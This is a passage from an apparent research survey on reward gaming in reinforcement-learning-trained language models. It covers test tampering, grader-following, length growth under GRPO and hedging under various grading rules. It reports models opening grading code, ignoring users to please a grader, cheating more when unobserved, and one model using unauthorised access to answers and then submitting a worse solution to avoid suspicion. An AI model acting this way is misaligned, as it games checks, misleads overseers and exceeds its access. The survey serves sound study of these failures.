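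Reward-seeking can lead to either soft or hard gaming. In the style experiments, the model wrote a working program but added a pointless habit that it thought the grader would reward, which resembles soft gaming. In another case, a user asked for an odd number while a block of metadata revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint deliberately ignored the user, which is hard gaming. The same training run produced both, depending on what the model thought the grader would check. More training may make a model more likely to follow its grader, with the particular grader determining whether that affects the choice of quotation marks or produces a wrong answer.

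Some of the behaviour was present early in training. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both the earliest and the latest checkpoints looked for or opened the grading code in up to a third of samples. Models can also misjudge what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise that it is in a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

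Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to modify the unit tests. When choosing between list comprehensions and loops, the test-tampering version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The test-tampering version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Tampering with tests had not taught either model anything about list style. If hard gaming in training makes a model more likely to follow graders' preferences in general, it could lead to more soft gaming later. People usually expect the opposite progression, from soft gaming to hard.

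Something similar may be happening inside Anthropic's models. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of the company's report, Claude Fable 5 represents easily hacked environments differently from secure ones, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. So the model was using that representation to earn reward, though Højmark and colleagues do not say whether it did so legitimately or through exploits.

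In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model, before and after RLVR and did not find the same trend. Olmo 3 models had also produced no shortcuts on Helff and colleagues' train puzzles. Perhaps Olmo 3's RLVR was too light or too narrow. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could come from a poor set-up.

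The narrowness of the training tasks could matter because an exploit usually works in only one environment. Overwriting a particular test file earns nothing on a maths problem, whereas working out what the grader checks can earn reward almost anywhere. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model of the competition between such exploits and reward-seeking, implies that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to win. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is required for it to win, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. If this is right, the number of different environments should count as a form of optimization strength, alongside updates and rollouts. Reasoning-era training has probably increased all three.

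### How a rare exploit can take over suddenly

A jump in behaviour doesn't require a jump in pressure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, where it relates a change in a population's average trait to the reproductive success of its members. In training, the "population" is the set of responses a policy might write. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ shows a trait and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose an update multiplies the probability of each response by $w(y)$. Probabilities still have to sum to 1, so the average of $w$ is 1. In this simple case, the trait's rate $T$ changes by

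$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[w s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(w, s)$$

A trait becomes more common if the responses that show it tend to gain probability. In the paper's experiments, the reward included quality but not the trait. The two were correlated, so the trait rose by "hitchhiking" on quality. The equation's predictions matched this rise very closely over repeated GRPO updates. So if a model becomes more cheerful during training, a developer can't conclude that the grader rewards cheerfulness.

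The experiments also varied how common the trait was at the start. If no response showed it, it could not grow, however strong the correlation. For a trait with starting rate $p$, the covariance works out as

$$\text{Cov}(w,s) = p(1-p)\,(\bar w_1 - \bar w_0)$$

where $\bar w_1$ and $\bar w_0$ are the average multipliers for responses with and without the trait. For flattery in half of all responses, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. For an exploit in one response per million, it is about 0.000001. Even if the exploit's edge in the multiplier were 100 times as large, flattery would at first gain ground 2,500 times as fast.

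An exploit's growth compounds. If every update multiplies its odds by the same factor, the exploit takes about as long to grow from one in a million responses to 1% as from 1% to 99%. A developer who could notice hacking only once it reached 1% of responses would see none for the first half of that time, then see it spread to nearly all responses in the second half. This assumes that the exploit keeps the same advantage and that rollouts keep sampling it, which is doubtful when only one response in a million uses it. If both assumptions hold, a run could change from soft to hard gaming with no change in the signal or the strength of training.

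Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it across different reinforcement-learning pipelines. Such a method could have helped the o3 study, which shows reward-seeking rising but doesn't identify which part of the training raised it. If the decomposition is reliable, a developer who trained a model with both unit tests and a learned judge might be able to work out how much each contributed to a particular kind of gaming.

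Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) also argues, from the company's experience across many domains, that reward hacking depends on training dynamics as well as on badly specified rewards. It criticizes the usual view, which blames only the rewards, for offering little advice beyond writing better ones.

### Changing the recipe and timing the onset

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of optimization is to keep the same check and loophole and change only the training settings. Deng and colleagues did this in the SimHack runs. One group of runs used 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, and the policy could overwrite the assertions in the unit tests. The researchers tried 31 settings, varying the choice and order of problems, the number of rollouts per prompt, the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty. The other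 group used 950 problems with the example tests shown in the prompt, so the policy could hard-code their answers. For this group, they kept the settings fixed and varied the random seed, using ten seeds for each model and training for up to 400 steps.

These settings changed when gaming began, which supports the part of the optimization explanation that concerns timing. The results don't show soft gaming turning into hard gaming, because Deng and colleagues supplied a hard exploit in each case and timed its spread. The move from ordinary bugs to hard-coding in the second group barely counts as such a change, because an ordinary bug is a mistake that happens to pass and is hard to describe as soft gaming.

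When a policy already relies on an exploit, more training mostly makes it use that exploit more. In the digit-string experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, this also happened with a second starting model that had been trained on a different mixture of examples. The hacked share of its accepted answers rose from 61.2% to 99.5%.

Loosening the limits on optimization doesn't always lead to exploits, either. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), weakening GRPO's KL penalty led a model to write shorter answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned reward. The paper attributes this to the way GRPO averages its loss over each response, which favours short answers. Giving more weight to the reward for correct format countered the tendency. This is closer to soft gaming than to hard, because the model still answered the question and the bias came from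 the training algorithm, not the grader.

How quickly a policy finds an exploit also depends on what it tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a dataset of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than EleutherAI expected. Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. That instruction changes what the models explore but not how their answers are checked, so the result supports the view that exploration can be the bottleneck.

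The starting model also mattered. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family generalized the hacking to other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 did. Two developers who use the same check and the same amount of training could therefore see very different amounts of hard gaming if they start from different models.

### Released models as a natural experiment

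Commercial models offer a rough comparison at a much larger scale. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tracks how often released models hack. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the models it tracks had heavy reinforcement learning, so this range suggests that strong optimization alone is not enough to cause hard gaming.

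The ranking makes it hard to believe that the amount of training varies as much as the hacking does, though in principle it could. Google uses the name "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models, so it would not be expected to spend the most on them. OpenAI's models don't fit a simple trend either. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding, from June 2026, that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Astra came out later, and OpenAI is unlikely to have cut back sharply on reinforcement learning in between. However, METR and Gray Swan use different tests, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

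The type of signal alone can't explain the large differences in hacking rates between leading models either, because their developers all train them on automatic checks of code and maths.

The tracker rules out a single cause but proves little else. Developers don't publish how many rollouts they used, what rewards they combined or which loopholes they closed. They also train their models not to cheat, so a low rate might mean that a model never learned to hack or that later training suppressed the habit. The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, whereas the tracker covers only finished products.

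Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. One researcher found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with the same weights and training history, cheated in 7% of runs when told that it was being tested and 34% otherwise. If some models recognise Gray Swan's tests and others don't, part of the spread in its rates comes from that difference rather than from how much the models would cheat in ordinary work.

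A model may even hide a successful hack. Højmark and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

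## Growing response length under verifiable rewards

R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer during training, although its reward depended only on the final answer and the format. Other models trained with RLVR have often done the same. Soft gaming doesn't explain this growth, because it requires a grader that over-rewards something, and an answer check gives a correct answer the same reward at 200 tokens as at 20,000. Longer reasoning may be right more often, the training loss may penalize long wrong answers less, or habits that help on hard problems may spread to easy ones. If the growth were soft gaming, it would count against the view that the type of reward signal determines the type of gaming, because a programmatic check would have caused the kind of drift that people associate with preference models.

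### Longer reasoning that earns its reward

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained families of models that differed mainly in how strongly training discouraged length. In the models trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy on the AIME 2025 maths problems rose with average length over the whole range they tried, from 13.3% to 21.5%. The extra tokens improved accuracy on those problems, which is what the designers wanted, so this growth isn't gaming.

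On AIME 2024, by contrast, the best policy scored 24.7% with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the policy with no length penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Still, when 64 answers were sampled per problem, the most common answer kept getting more accurate as length grew in many settings, even where individual answers varied more and their average accuracy had stalled or fallen. A developer who takes a majority vote could therefore benefit from lengths that reduce accuracy for a user who asks once.

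### How GRPO goes easier on long wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage and then averages over the rollout's tokens. Leaving out clipping and any KL penalty, it maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\,\big(\rho_{i,1}+\rho_{i,2}+\dots+\rho_{i,\ell_i}\big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of its $t$-th token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Each token therefore carries a weight of $A_i/\ell_i$. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division biases the policy's length. Take answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens with an advantage of +1 if right and −1 if wrong:

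| | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

The update is the same as if the developer had scored the short wrong answer −0.01 and the long one −0.001, without dividing. Training makes both less likely, but it pushes ten times as hard against the short one, so the wrong answers the policy still gives tend to be long. Among right answers, the division favours short ones. A policy should therefore drift toward longer answers when it is mostly wrong and shorter ones when it is mostly right.

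Liu and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on high-school competition problems with standard GRPO and with a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide the loss by each answer's length. Both runs gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers lengthened in both as the reward rose. Under standard GRPO, they kept lengthening after the reward's rise had slowed. Dr. GRPO kept length from "growing wildly" and made wrong answers on benchmarks substantially shorter.

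So part of the growth came from the loss, because the reward signal was held fixed. Liu and colleagues plot the remaining growth but don't quantify it. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of rewards. That division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length division. Both divisions, though, are part of the learning rule rather than the reward.

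The extra length does not seem to have improved accuracy much. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on only its right answers or only its wrong ones, with and without the bias. Removing the bias changed accuracy on AIME 2024 by less than two percentage points in either case.

The bias also appears outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. All five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. Some well-known replications of R1-Zero's growing answers had used this code.

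A calculation in *Cliff* (2026) helps with the growth that remains. If every token carries its full advantage, with no division, each rollout pushes on length in proportion to its advantage times its length. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so with $n$ right answers of advantage $A_+$ the total is

$$\sum_i A_i\,\ell_i = n\,A_+\,\big(\bar L_{\text{right}} - \bar L_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

where $\bar L$ is an average length. Suppose eight right answers average 400 tokens and eight wrong ones average 600. The advantages are +1 and −1, and the sum is −1,600, a push toward shorter answers. On this account, the corrected loss lengthens answers only when the longer answers to a prompt are more often the right ones. The growth that remained in Liu and colleagues' corrected run would then be mostly honest. But the calculation treats each prompt separately, and a real network shares its parameters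 across prompts.

### Growth among wrong answers

If the division causes the growth, wrong answers should account for most of it. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL in Name Only?* on Countdown, a game in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. During GRPO training, wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while right answers grew only slightly. They also tried a simpler rule that raises the probability of right answers and, optionally, lowers that of wrong ones. Length stayed roughly flat when the model learned only from right answers, but grew again when it also learned from wrong ones.

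This fits Liu and colleagues' argument well, but the model that learned only from right answers, whose responses didn't get longer, solved 53.6% of test problems, against 71.4% under GRPO. Some of the missing length may therefore have been useful, although a smaller model did better learning only from right answers (44.0%) than under GRPO (37.7%). Selection can also make wrong answers longer on average. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are the harder ones, which tend to get longer attempts, so the average can rise even if the length of its answers to each problem doesn't change.

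The effect can be small early in training. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO lengthened incorrect answers to grade-school maths problems from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct answers stayed at 212.

Nohara and colleagues saw a similar effect by accident when they tried a published method that samples 16 answers per problem and trains only on the eight shortest. The model's answers became longer than without the filter, although the method should have shortened them. The researchers suspect that discarding the long wrong answers also removed the penalty for writing them.

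### Other learning rules, other lengths

Developers often make several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the policy moves away from the version that generated them. GRPO corrects for this with a separate ratio $\rho$ for each token. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant, uses one ratio per response and clips whole responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with each algorithm, changing only the loss. The model's answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

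GSPO also divides each response's loss by its length, so it also favours short right answers and long wrong ones. The researchers argue that its clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates. They cancelled the division by multiplying each response's loss by its length. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, this raised the average answer length from 6,757 to 11,014 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 from 76.7% to 83.6%. Removing a length bias from the loss therefore made these answers longer, whereas it had made Liu and colleagues' answers shorter.

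Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the bias in GRPO "not very significant", because right and wrong answers roughly balance in each step. That conflicts with the Dr. GRPO result, but the starting model may explain the difference. Dividing by length matters more when answers to the same prompt vary a lot in length. Nohara and colleagues found that the standard deviation of length divided by the mean was 1.10 for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but only 0.45 for a model that had already learned to write long reasoning. GRPO's standard loss made training unstable on the base model, whose wrong answers became much longer than its right ones, but not on the model trained for long reasoning. The Dr. GRPO result also came from a base model.

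Newer training recipes can make answers longer or shorter. DAPO divides its loss by the total number of tokens in a group, so every token counts equally. With this loss and one update per batch, Nohara and colleagues saw the answers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base grow throughout training. When they used DAPO's default of 16 updates per batch, the answers began to shrink, and accuracy also fell. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a different rule for sharing credit among tokens led to average answers of 3,275 tokens, compared with 1,208 under GRPO. The GRPO average ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens, depending on the random seed for the training data.

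Verifiable rewards do not always lengthen answers, and the training problems also affect whether they do. Liu, Yin and colleagues found that GSPO shortened answers when they trained on a mixed set of science and diagram questions, but lengthened them when they added a set of harder maths problems. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), GRPO with a reward for the outcome alone shortened answers to questions about audio to almost nothing.

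### From hard problems to easy ones

Answers also grow on problems the model already solves reliably. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, collected prompts that a model solved in every rollout before training. Such prompts contribute nothing to the GRPO update, but the model's answers to them still got longer during training, as did its answers to easy test problems.

The researchers counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce checking or second thoughts. These words became more common on hard problems, where they may help, and to a lesser extent on problems that the model always solved. Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy learns to hesitate on hard problems and generalizes this behavior to easy ones. Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, also lengthened the same base model's answers to the easy prompts.

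Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. The answers were all correct or all wrong for 53% of the problems in one set and 73% in the other.

As a remedy, Wu and colleagues cut off unusually long answers in groups where every answer was right. A truncated answer usually lacks its final result and fails the check, so the model learns to avoid answers that long. The cuts affected only about 0.5% of responses. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, response length on MATH-500, a set of fairly easy problems, fell from 4,026 tokens to 1,293, while accuracy rose from 92.2% to 94.3%. The recipe also included a limit of 8,000 tokens during training and two other changes, so the cuts may not explain the whole improvement. But the result is strong evidence that the model didn't need the extra tokens.

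The habit's spread from hard problems to easy ones doesn't explain why it formed on the hard ones. It may have formed because reconsidering an answer leads to right answers there, or because the loss penalized long wrong responses less per token. Wu and colleagues used the standard GRPO loss, which divides by response length, so both explanations are possible.

### Length when the reward model likes it

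Under RLHF, the reward can favour length. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) credits this diagnosis to earlier work, including *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023), which examined how length and reward are related in RLHF. *ODIN* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate length from quality inside the reward model. The same repair can't be made to an answer check, because its score doesn't depend on length.

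Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B against a preference model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B against a check of its maths answers. The DeepSeek model already wrote long reasoning before this training.

| Signal | Benchmark | Average tokens, before and after | Score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model | Arena-Hard-Auto | 1,171 → 2,343 | 77.2 → 90.6 |
| Preference model | AlpacaEval | 778 → 1,670 | 50.2 → 53.5 |
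| Answer check | AIME 2024 | 13,213 → 11,079 | 52.4 → 57.1 |
| Answer check | AIME 2025 | 14,032 → 12,540 | 39.4 → 44.7 |
| Answer check | AMC 2023 | 6,385 → 7,256 | 89.8 → 90.3 |
| Answer check | MATH-500 | 3,994 → 5,006 | 92.1 → 92.1 |

Under the preference model, answers roughly doubled in length on both chat benchmarks. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, answers on AlpacaEval grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Under the answer check, answers got shorter on the two hardest sets and longer on the two easier ones. The MATH-500 answers were 25% longer and no more accurate, as one would expect if habits from hard problems spread to easier ones. The two halves of the table use different models and tasks, so they aren't a controlled comparison of reward signals.

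The loss formula in Li and colleagues' paper does not divide by length. If their code matches the formula, the bias that Liu and colleagues found can't explain the doubling, and the preference model is the most likely cause. But Liu and colleagues often found code that didn't match its formula, so Li and colleagues' code may not match either.

To control length, Li and colleagues multiplied each reward by

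$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar\ell$ is the group's average and $\alpha$ is 0.33. An answer of average length keeps about 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps about 60%. An answer that earns zero gains nothing from being short. With this change, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers of 1,178 tokens, about as short as before training. The same change cut MATH-500 answers to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. A length penalty can therefore remove excess length whatever caused it, so its success says little about the cause. Under a preference model it can also push the policy toward other over-rewarded features, as it did when Lamparth and colleagues' model became overconfident.

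### A cause that neither explanation names

Growing length is thus a poor example of soft gaming under a programmatic signal. A long wrong answer earns no more reward than a short wrong one, and the model cannot gain more reward on a prompt it always solves. Longer answers earn more only by being correct. This case should not count against the signal explanation. The sufficiency check and the "Certainly" experiment are better counterexamples to it.

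Designers also care about money and time, and a model that spends 12,000 tokens where 6,600 would do better wastes both. The answer check doesn't measure that waste, so the proxy reward differs from the true objective. This gap explains why nothing stops responses from growing, but it doesn't explain why the growth starts, because a reward that ignores length doesn't favor long answers over short ones.

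Optimization strength doesn't explain the growth in response length much better than reward type does. More updates may move a policy further, but GRPO and GSPO moved the same model's response length in opposite directions under the same reward and set-up. The difference came from the learning rule, which is how an algorithm turns rewards into updates. Some growth remains after developers correct the loss, and Nohara and colleagues' results suggest that this growth is partly useful and partly wasteful, depending on the problems.

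The learning rule can distort length even when the reward accounts for it. Li and colleagues tested a method that slightly reduces the reward for right answers that are long for their group. At a strength of 0.01, a right answer should lose at most about 1% of its reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.0%, with answers of 1,349 tokens, compared with 87.2% and 5,788 tokens under plain GRPO. If the training problems were similar, the shorter answers also earned less reward, since a wrong answer loses 100 times as much reward as a long one. A policy that gamed the reward would have kept its accuracy. A likely cause is that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which magnifies the length penalty whenever every answer in a group is right.

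## Hedging, guessing and multiple answers under verifiable rewards

Hedging, like longer answers, is a soft effect that people attribute to verifiable rewards. The word can mean three things, and each earns reward under different grading rules. Suppose a user asks what year a bank opened, and the model gives 1812 a 40% chance of being right and 1813 a 30% chance. It could express uncertainty, for example by answering "I don't know". It could list both years in case one matches. Or it could give a vague answer that a judge might accept, such as "early nineteenth century".

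### What each grading rule rewards

These are the average rewards for each response to the bank question:

| Grading rule | "1812" | "1812, 1813" | "I don't know" | "Early nineteenth century" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match: 1 if the answer equals the reference, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match, minus 3 points for a wrong answer | −1.40 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Containment: 1 if the reference appears anywhere in the answer | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
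| F1 on the words shared with the reference | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient judge: 1 for any answer that covers the reference | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | up to 1 |

Under exact match, a guess never scores below an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some guess always has a chance of scoring. GRPO can make the incentive to guess strong because it heavily reinforces rare successes, such as one correct guess in a group of abstentions. Plain exact matching should therefore make models express less uncertainty.

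To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 on average and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. Adding $t/(1-t)$ to every score and multiplying by $1-t$ turns this into a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for "I don't know". GRPO's advantages are the same under both versions, so penalizing errors and giving partial credit for abstaining create the same incentive. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the credit for abstaining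 and found that moderate amounts could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Listing several answers raises the expected reward only if the checker gives credit for a partial match. Suppose the reference is one word and the answer lists $k$ one-word candidates, including the right one. Recall is 1 and precision is $1/k$, so F1 is $2/(k+1)$. If the model's two best candidates have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, listing both gives an expected F1 of $\tfrac{2}{3}(p_1+p_2)$, which is higher than $p_1$ whenever $p_2$ is more than half of $p_1$. F1 therefore discourages long lists but can still reward a short one when the top two candidates have similar probabilities.

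These incentives don't depend on whether code or a language model does the grading. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", and three of those nine use language models as graders. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores answers from 1 to 10, but the grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts.

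### Certainty after binary rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested how a right-or-wrong reward affects a model's stated confidence. They used GRPO without a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. In one run, they rewarded only exact matches. In another, they also asked the model for a confidence between 0 and 1 and scored it. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, on HotpotQA and on six datasets the models hadn't trained on.

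| | Before training | Exact match | Exact match plus confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA accuracy | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Under exact match, calibration error fell on HotpotQA and rose on the other datasets, and both results are consistent with a model that always claims to be certain. Such a model's calibration error equals its error rate, and the two match in the table, at 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the other datasets. The model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The improvement on HotpotQA came from higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates.

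The change was probably small, because the starting model already barely hedged. If that model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence would have been about 93% on both sets of questions. The researchers also asked for confidence only at evaluation, and the exact-match run never scored it. The increase is therefore better described as a side effect of training than as reward gaming.

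The confidence score in the other run changes the reward to

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the best choice is $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. A model that is 60% likely to be right earns 0.36 by saying so and only 0.20 by claiming certainty. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model should still give its most likely answer. Without the first term, the rule would have a loophole: a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration are open to this trick.

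A reward can also make a model abstain much more often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives 1 for a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained before, abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set about obscure facts, and on 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Always abstaining would have earned full reward, but the model still answered almost half of PopQA. This may be partly because right answers and abstentions earn the same reward, so the model gains little by abstaining on questions it usually gets right.

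Binary rewards also tend to make a model repeat the same answer across samples. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers, and rewarded only the final number. Within a few updates the model dropped its reasoning and gave terse answers. When they sampled up to 256 answers per problem, the chance that at least one was right was almost the same as the chance that the most common answer was right, so extra samples added very little.

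### Training a model to list answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, write that ordinary RLVR trains a model "to commit to one answer, not to hedge across several". They changed the reward to encourage listing several answers. The model had to give three different answers and earned a point for each one in the reference set. If a question has only one right answer, the model earns the point when any of its three answers matches.

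Researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to give three answers to HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs. The right answer was among the three for 27% of questions, compared with 23% when a model trained to give single answers was asked for three. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be correct, they drew 30 diagnoses per case from each type of model. The model trained to list answers gave about eight different diagnoses, and the single-answer model gave about four. However, the first diagnosis listed was right 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer model's diagnosis.

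These lists aren't gaming, because the designers asked for them. But they show that a programmatic reward can train a model either to commit to one answer or to list several, depending on what the reward counts.

### Lists that nobody asked for

The clearest unwanted case comes from Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, who trained agents to answer questions with a search engine. They first rewarded recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to add a lot of irrelevant information. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

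$$0.2 \times \min\!\left(\max\!\left(\log_2 \frac{\text{answer length}}{8 \times \text{reference length}},\ 0\right),\ 4\right)$$

Answers became much shorter, but the model still gamed the reward by listing possible answers. This is unsurprising because the penalty starts only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the reference. Eight one-word guesses at a one-word answer therefore incur no penalty, and 16 incur a penalty of only 0.2.

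Replacing the programmatic word count with a learned signal, a language-model judge that scored answers 0 or 1, largely solved the problem. In an evaluation by a language model, the resulting policy scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on recall and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. The evaluator and the training judge were both 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, which probably favoured the policy trained with the judge.

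*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared three programmatic rewards for a similar search agent: exact match, containment and F1. The model trained on containment often gave long responses with extraneous information around the right answer, but this had only a modest effect on its scores. On HotpotQA, 65.0% of its answers contained the reference and 53.4% matched it exactly, a gap of 11.6 points, compared with 7.4 for the model trained on F1. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the containment model's gap was slightly smaller than the F1 model's.

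*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that training with "exact match" often led a policy to write overlong answers to raise the chance of including the right one, so the researchers switched to F1. A strict match would give such an answer zero, so their check was presumably closer to testing whether the response contained the right answer. The payoff calculation suggests that F1 also encourages longer answers. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), answers were about 18% longer under F1 than under exact match during the first 250 steps, and the model trained on exact match did better on both measures. Song and colleagues found that training on F1 gave better performance, so neither rule is clearly better for search agents.

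There are few documented cases of hedging under purely programmatic rewards. The search-agent cases are brief observations, without counts of how often the model listed multiple answers, and all of them seem to involve checks that gave credit for partial matches. The closest parallel with good numbers is in *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), though it concerns actions instead of answers. A chemistry agent earned reward for recall of the tools it should call, and it learned to call everything. Adding precision to the reward raised its F1 for tool choice from 32.82 to 95.38 and brought its number of calls close to the correct average of 3.15.

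### Answers that satisfy a judge

Learned judges can also reward a model for listing several answers. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned to predict what a person would say next, with a small Qwen model as the judge. Among other tricks, it put several possible lines of dialogue in parentheses. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but new tricks appeared. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers did not use for training.

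Vague answers can earn reward only from a judge that interprets them. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pilot runs in which a vision-language model learned to answer a counting problem with "a correct number between 0 and 10". When a relativity problem asked for a speed, the model answered "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Some language-model graders gave these answers high rewards. The counting answer is closer to hard gaming, because the model earns reward without counting anything, though both answers sound like ordinary hedging. The counting answer appeared after more than 500 iterations, about as late as the single-character answers that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, so long training may have mattered as well as the judge's leniency.

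The form of hedging depends on the details of the grading rule, which favours the view that gaming depends on the type of reward signal. It doesn't support the claim that programmatic signals are worse as a class, because lists of answers appeared under both code-based graders and learned judges, and the vague answers depended on a learned judge. An exact-match check would have rejected both the lists and the vague answers, but it would still have encouraged confident guessing.

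### Equal payoffs at the start, different results

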